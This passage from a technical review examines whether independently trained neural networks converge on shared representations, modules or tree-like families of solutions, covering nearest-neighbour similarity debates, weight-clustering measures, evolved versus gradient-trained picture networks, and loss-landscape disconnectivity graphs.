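This problem is at the centre of a current debate about whether AI models are converging on a common representation of the world. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare four positions in it:

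- Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared model of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. Their evidence was that vision and language models increasingly agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours.
- Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the scores for the agreement expected when inputs are paired at random. The trend mostly disappeared for CKA but remained for nearest neighbours, so they limited the claim to local neighbourhoods and called it Aristotelian.
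- Koepke and colleagues (2026) used larger test sets. The overlap between neighbours collapsed, and they concluded that the models share only coarse structure.
- You and colleagues (2026) found convergence in the neighbours and also in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

Shi and colleagues argue that these conclusions conflict largely because the tests differ in strictness. An image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% in a set of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% in a set of 100,000, so the same test is much stricter on the larger set. In several of their experiments, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set. The collapse that Koepke and colleagues found is therefore at least partly an effect of the test set's size.

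The spanning tree also adds little to the result for single nearest neighbours. It always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the vision and language models shared.

The correction for chance can mislead too. Gröger and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The highest of many scores is high even by chance, and Shi and colleagues show that this chance level can depend on properties of the model that change with its size. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, at mid-depth or at the end, the correction did not reverse the trend. It is still an open question whether models converge in their overall geometry as well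 as in local neighbourhoods.

The models in this debate differ in size, training data and often the type of input, so the results do not isolate the effect of a seed. Shi and colleagues studied independent runs of simple models and proved that, in a linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether distances between inputs agree from run to run. Experiments on that model confirmed the main predictions, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the proof's assumptions. There is no general rule yet for predicting which measures will show that two runs of a language model are similar.

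## Whether solutions share modules or form a tree

Matching heads or features one at a time can miss similarities in how whole networks are organised. For example, two runs might both represent colour and shape in separate parts of the network, even if no neuron in one closely matches a neuron in the other. A separate possibility is that solutions fall into families, with some closely related and others only distantly related.

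### Two definitions of a module

A module can be a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. It can also be a group whose removal damages one ability and leaves the others intact. Neither definition implies the other. Take a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₃ = h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

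y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − h₄

y₂ = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄

Every weight is 1 or −1, and every hidden neuron connects to both inputs and both outputs, so the connections don't divide the neurons into modules. The hidden neurons still form two functional modules, because h₃ and h₄ cancel in y₁, and h₁ and h₂ cancel in y₂. Removing h₁ and h₂ therefore turns y₁ into zero and leaves y₂ unchanged.

The opposite can happen too:

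y₁ = 0.1 ReLU(10x₁) + 0.1 ReLU(10x₂)

y₂ = 0.1 ReLU(10x₁) − 0.1 ReLU(10x₂)

Each hidden neuron has a connection of strength 10 to its own input and connections of only 0.1 to the outputs. The wiring therefore divides neatly into two parts, but removing either neuron damages both outputs.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured modules by connection alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and scored each division of the neurons into groups X₁ to X_k by

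n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the strength of all the connections of each neuron in the group. A lower score means clearer groups. Dividing the score by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it.

Every division of the first small network into two groups scores at least 1. The second network scores about 0.02 when it is divided so that each group has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. Setting its weights of 10 and 0.1 to 1 raises that score to 0.67 without changing the function. Rescaling is a symmetry, so two networks can have the same solution in the strictest sense and still differ in this measure.

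For the main experiments, Filan and colleagues used an algorithm that searches for 12 groups with a low score. Uneven weights can form clusters by accident, so they compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. These are some of the results after pruning, which removed 90% of the weights during the last part of training:

| Network and training | Average n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs with a lower score than every shuffle |
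|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with an L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Clustering beyond chance is therefore common but far from universal. Six published ImageNet networks were also more clustered than nearly all of their shuffled versions, though some only slightly (a ResNet-50 scored 4.13 against 4.19 after shuffling, where lower means more clustered). Even where clustering was clear, it was weak. In the fully connected networks trained with dropout, about 70% of a group's connection strength led outside the group, compared with 77% after shuffling.

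Pruning might have produced the clusters simply by removing certain connections. To test this, the researchers shuffled the surviving weights among the remaining connections. The trained networks still had lower scores than the shuffled ones, so the strengths of the connections mattered as well as their layout.

Another control makes it harder to interpret the clusters as specialised parts. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels and were no more clustered than expected by chance. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and became about as clustered as networks trained on digits. Clusters thus seem to come with successful fitting, even when the images have no edges, strokes or objects for separate modules to handle.

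Other datasets gave mixed evidence about specialisation. Clustering exceeded chance by more when networks had to add two unrelated digits in an image than when they had to name a single digit shown twice. This fits the idea that separate groups process separate digits. However, networks trained on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines were no more clustered than networks trained on the lines alone, although two kinds of picture should have encouraged two kinds of module.

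A measure based only on weights cannot show what a cluster does. To find out, one could switch off each cluster in turn and compare the damage to each ability with the damage from switching off a random group of the same size. Filan and colleagues cite Lu and Ester (2019), who grouped the neurons of a hidden layer in a different way and found groups with related functions that were important for classification.

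### Modules across runs

The degree of clustering hardly varied between runs. When Filan and colleagues divided each of ten networks trained with dropout to classify digits into ten groups, the scores averaged 6.69 with a standard deviation of only 0.035, against 7.42 for the shuffles. But networks with similar scores can still have different modules. Comparing the modules would require matching the neurons of two runs by their activity, then checking whether neurons grouped together in one run are also grouped together in the other.

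In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, which can be compared by function, only the slowest rhythm had its own module in every run.

The starting weights can affect how modular a network becomes. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplied the starting weights by 4.6 between neurons with the same tag and by 0.6 between neurons with different tags. About a tenth of the connections join matching tags, so the average strength stays the same. After training on digits and pruning, these networks scored 5.75, compared with 8.88 from an ordinary start (lower is more modular), with almost the same accuracy. A milder version of the method had little effect in convolutional networks. The change to the starting weights was large and systematic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tiny difference would rearrange the modules.

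### One picture, two kinds of search

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks trained by gradient descent tend to have badly organised internals, which it calls fractured entangled representations, even when they perform well. A representation is fractured if the network handles a single regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled if things that should be independent interfere with one another. In the opposite case, a unified factored representation, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart, which is close to being divided into modules by function.

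Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. A separate small network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel shows its behaviour on all the inputs of interest, and drawing each neuron's activity as a picture shows how the network builds up the result. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and the wiring between generations.

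Kumar and colleagues took the network that draws a skull and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked identical, but the insides did not:

- In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. Different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink.
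- In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a weight distorted the whole picture.

A butterfly and an apple gave similar results. The pairs agree in what they output and differ in the fifth sense of sameness.

The disorder might only reflect a poor choice of axes, since a rotation can make tidy features look scattered across neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined the activity along its main directions of variation, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, but the contrast remained. The paper shows only weight changes they selected, though they also published the full set.

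Three pictures are a small and favourable sample. Every target came from an evolved network, so a compact, symmetrical solution was certain to exist, which nobody can guarantee for photographs or language. The comparison is also between evolved and trained networks, which differ in their entire search method rather than slightly in their initialisation. It doesn't compare trained networks with each other, so we can't tell from it whether runs from different seeds are fractured in similar ways.

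The proposed cause is nonetheless path dependence. The skull's ancestors acquired symmetry between iterations 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull, and everything later built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead optimised for the finished picture from the start. Having a fixed target may matter more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at a fixed picture, produced much more bloated networks than those Picbreeder's visitors had bred.

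The evidence for fracture in language models is much weaker. GPT-3 (2020) correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence of separate procedures for adding. But a single procedure could have failed in the same way if it received less reliable numbers in one context. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

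### Better organisation by gradient descent

Later work suggests that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions with the right constraints. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, reset the trainable weights to new random values and retrained the network. Many of its features were symmetrical, though it never became as orderly as the original. They also started from a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. This cut 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number.

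Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull, butterfly or apple. The score is the share of weights that passed this test. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell when the researchers added or removed layers. But a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes, so a high score can indicate robustness without showing that the network has meaningful parts.

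Sheppard, Lehman, Stanley and a colleague took a different route. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), they added a second network that tries to compress the first network's activity and rebuild it. The first network then minimises

L = L_task + λ L_rebuild

where L_rebuild is the second network's error and λ sets its importance. For the butterfly, one version squeezed each neuron's whole activity picture through just two numbers. A symmetrical pattern survives this better than an irregular patchwork, so training favours neurons with regular patterns. The result was a visibly more orderly butterfly network. Gradient descent found its weights, but its architecture still came from the evolved network.

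Since the penalty rewards regularity, regular features are partly to be expected. Sheppard and colleagues' test on division modulo 97 is more independent, because its result doesn't depend on how regular the networks look. Transformers trained with weight decay and the fastest version of the penalty needed about a twelfth as many steps to answer unseen problems as transformers trained with weight decay alone, comparing medians over eight seeds.

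Organisation also affects what happens when training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x from ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and trained others with SGD to compute the same function. They then fine-tuned each network only on positive x, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and then raising it back to 1. After 20 cycles, the hand-built network still worked well on negative x, while the trained ones had lost much more accuracy there. The advantage shrank when the slope changed in one jump, and disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth wave without the absolute value function's symmetry.

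The evolved picture networks also forgot less when the researchers fine-tuned them on one region, such as the skull's mouth, and measured the damage elsewhere. The researchers made most of the new targets by changing a single weight in the evolved network, which could have made the test too easy for it. But the evolved networks kept their advantage on two targets made by an image-editing model, a differently opened mouth and a smaller nose. Some other edited targets worked less well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, even though the original solution was still available.

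So the networks differ in more than how their neurons look. However, forgetting mainly reveals entanglement rather than fracture. A network that handled positive and negative x with completely separate weights would be fractured, but training it on one side could not damage the other.

### Three distances and a tree

Whether solutions form a tree depends on the distances between runs, not on hierarchies within each network, such as the animal–plant split, or on rules based on syntax trees.

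In a family tree, two siblings are equally distant from a cousin, because both connect to the cousin through the same grandparents. Distances with this property are called ultrametric. In any set of three, the two largest must be equal:

| | A to B | A to C | B to C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings A and B, cousin C | 2 | 5 | 5 | Passes |
| Three points along a road | 2 | 5 | 3 | Fails |

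Real distances are never exactly equal, so a test needs a tolerance and a comparison with chance. It also needs a spread of distances. If all runs are equally far apart, every triple of runs passes, but the only tree is a star in which no two runs are more closely related than any others. Independent image classifiers show this pattern in their raw weights, because nearly all pairs of weight vectors are close to perpendicular. Reordering the neurons can change these distances, so a proper test would first match neurons across the networks or compare the networks' predictions instead.

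Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues avoided the reordering problem in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) by studying a tree committee machine, where "tree" refers to the wiring. Each of the 50 hidden neurons receives its own 20 of the 1,000 inputs, so neurons cannot swap places. Near the largest number of randomly labelled examples that gradient descent could fit, about 1.8 per weight, the solutions had cosine similarities close to 0.6. If the solution vectors have equal length, every pair is about 0.9 times that length apart, so any three solutions pass the ultrametric test trivially because they are roughly equidistant.

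With far fewer examples, the solutions in their analysis form a star in another sense. A central set of robust solutions connects to all the others by paths along which the size of the weights stays constant and no training errors occur, while typical solutions do not connect to one another directly. But the calculation uses a simplifying assumption, replica symmetry, which excludes nested groups of solutions from the start, so the result is not evidence against a deeper tree.

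The 100 fine-tuned BERT networks come closer to forming a tree, though a very shallow one with a single split. Barriers mainly separated runs in one group from runs in the other, so if two runs come from the same group and a third from the other, one of the three pairs has a small barrier and the other two have large ones. Runs near the boundary between the groups blur this pattern.

### Trees drawn from the loss landscape

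Chemists have long drawn trees of a different kind, called disconnectivity graphs, to map the stable shapes of a molecule. For a neural network, each branch ends at a local minimum of the loss. To draw the graph, researchers set a ceiling on the loss and group all minima connected by a path that never rises above it. As they raise the ceiling, groups merge and their branches join, until a single trunk remains.

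A disconnectivity graph is a tree for any landscape. Suppose the lowest route from A to B climbs to a loss of 2, and the lowest route from B to C climbs to 5. A can then reach C through B without going above 5. No lower route from A to C exists, because B could reach C by going to A and then following that route. The three heights are 2, 5 and 5, and the two highest are always equal, as a tree requires. Barriers along straight lines don't have to fit a tree, because the straight line from A to C generally doesn't pass through B. The informative part of a disconnectivity graph is therefore its shape, especially whether it has one main funnel or several separated by high barriers.

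In small networks, the minima of the loss function have mostly formed a single funnel. Researchers mapped a network with one hidden layer and 74 weights that predicts which of four arrangements three atoms will settle into. They found 122 minima, nearly all equally accurate on unseen examples, with relatively easy routes down towards the best one. Networks with about the same number of weights had at least 3,630 minima with two hidden layers and at least 13,298 with three. Smaller funnels began to appear within the main one when the researchers weakened the L2 penalty and removed a sixth or a third of the connections from a five-neuron network.

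A single funnel with many short branches looks more like a collection of minor variations than a set of distinct families. However, these maps cover tiny networks, and they show which minima exist and how they connect, not which ones a training run reaches.

### Family trees of copied runs

Researchers could also create a family tree on purpose by copying a network partway through training, continuing the copies with different data orders, and repeatedly copying the results later in training. Copies that split later tend to end with lower barriers between them. If the same holds for distance, and the distance depends only on when two runs split, the finished networks will pass the ultrametric test. For example, if runs that split at step 1,000 end 6 apart and runs that split at step 10,000 end 2 apart, then two runs that split at step 10,000 and a third that split from them at step 1,000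 have distances of 2, 6 and 6.

Frankle and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues compared copies in pairs, but this test needs at least three related runs. Runs can also pass the test because the experimenter's copying schedule creates a tree by itself. For example, copies that wander at random through a space with very many dimensions, taking steps of length 1, are about √(2n) apart when each has taken n steps since their split. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, two copies that split at step 600 end about 28 apart, and both end about 40 from a copy that split off at step 200. These distances pass the test, although the space has no valleys and the walk has no branching points.

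Varying the time of the split in small steps could separate the two explanations. Under a random walk, the final distance would shrink smoothly as the split came later, whereas with a branching point it would drop suddenly once the split came after the branching point. Runs from unrelated starting weights would provide another check because they have no shared history. If their distances formed nested groups at several levels, the groups would have to come from the task, the architecture or the training method.
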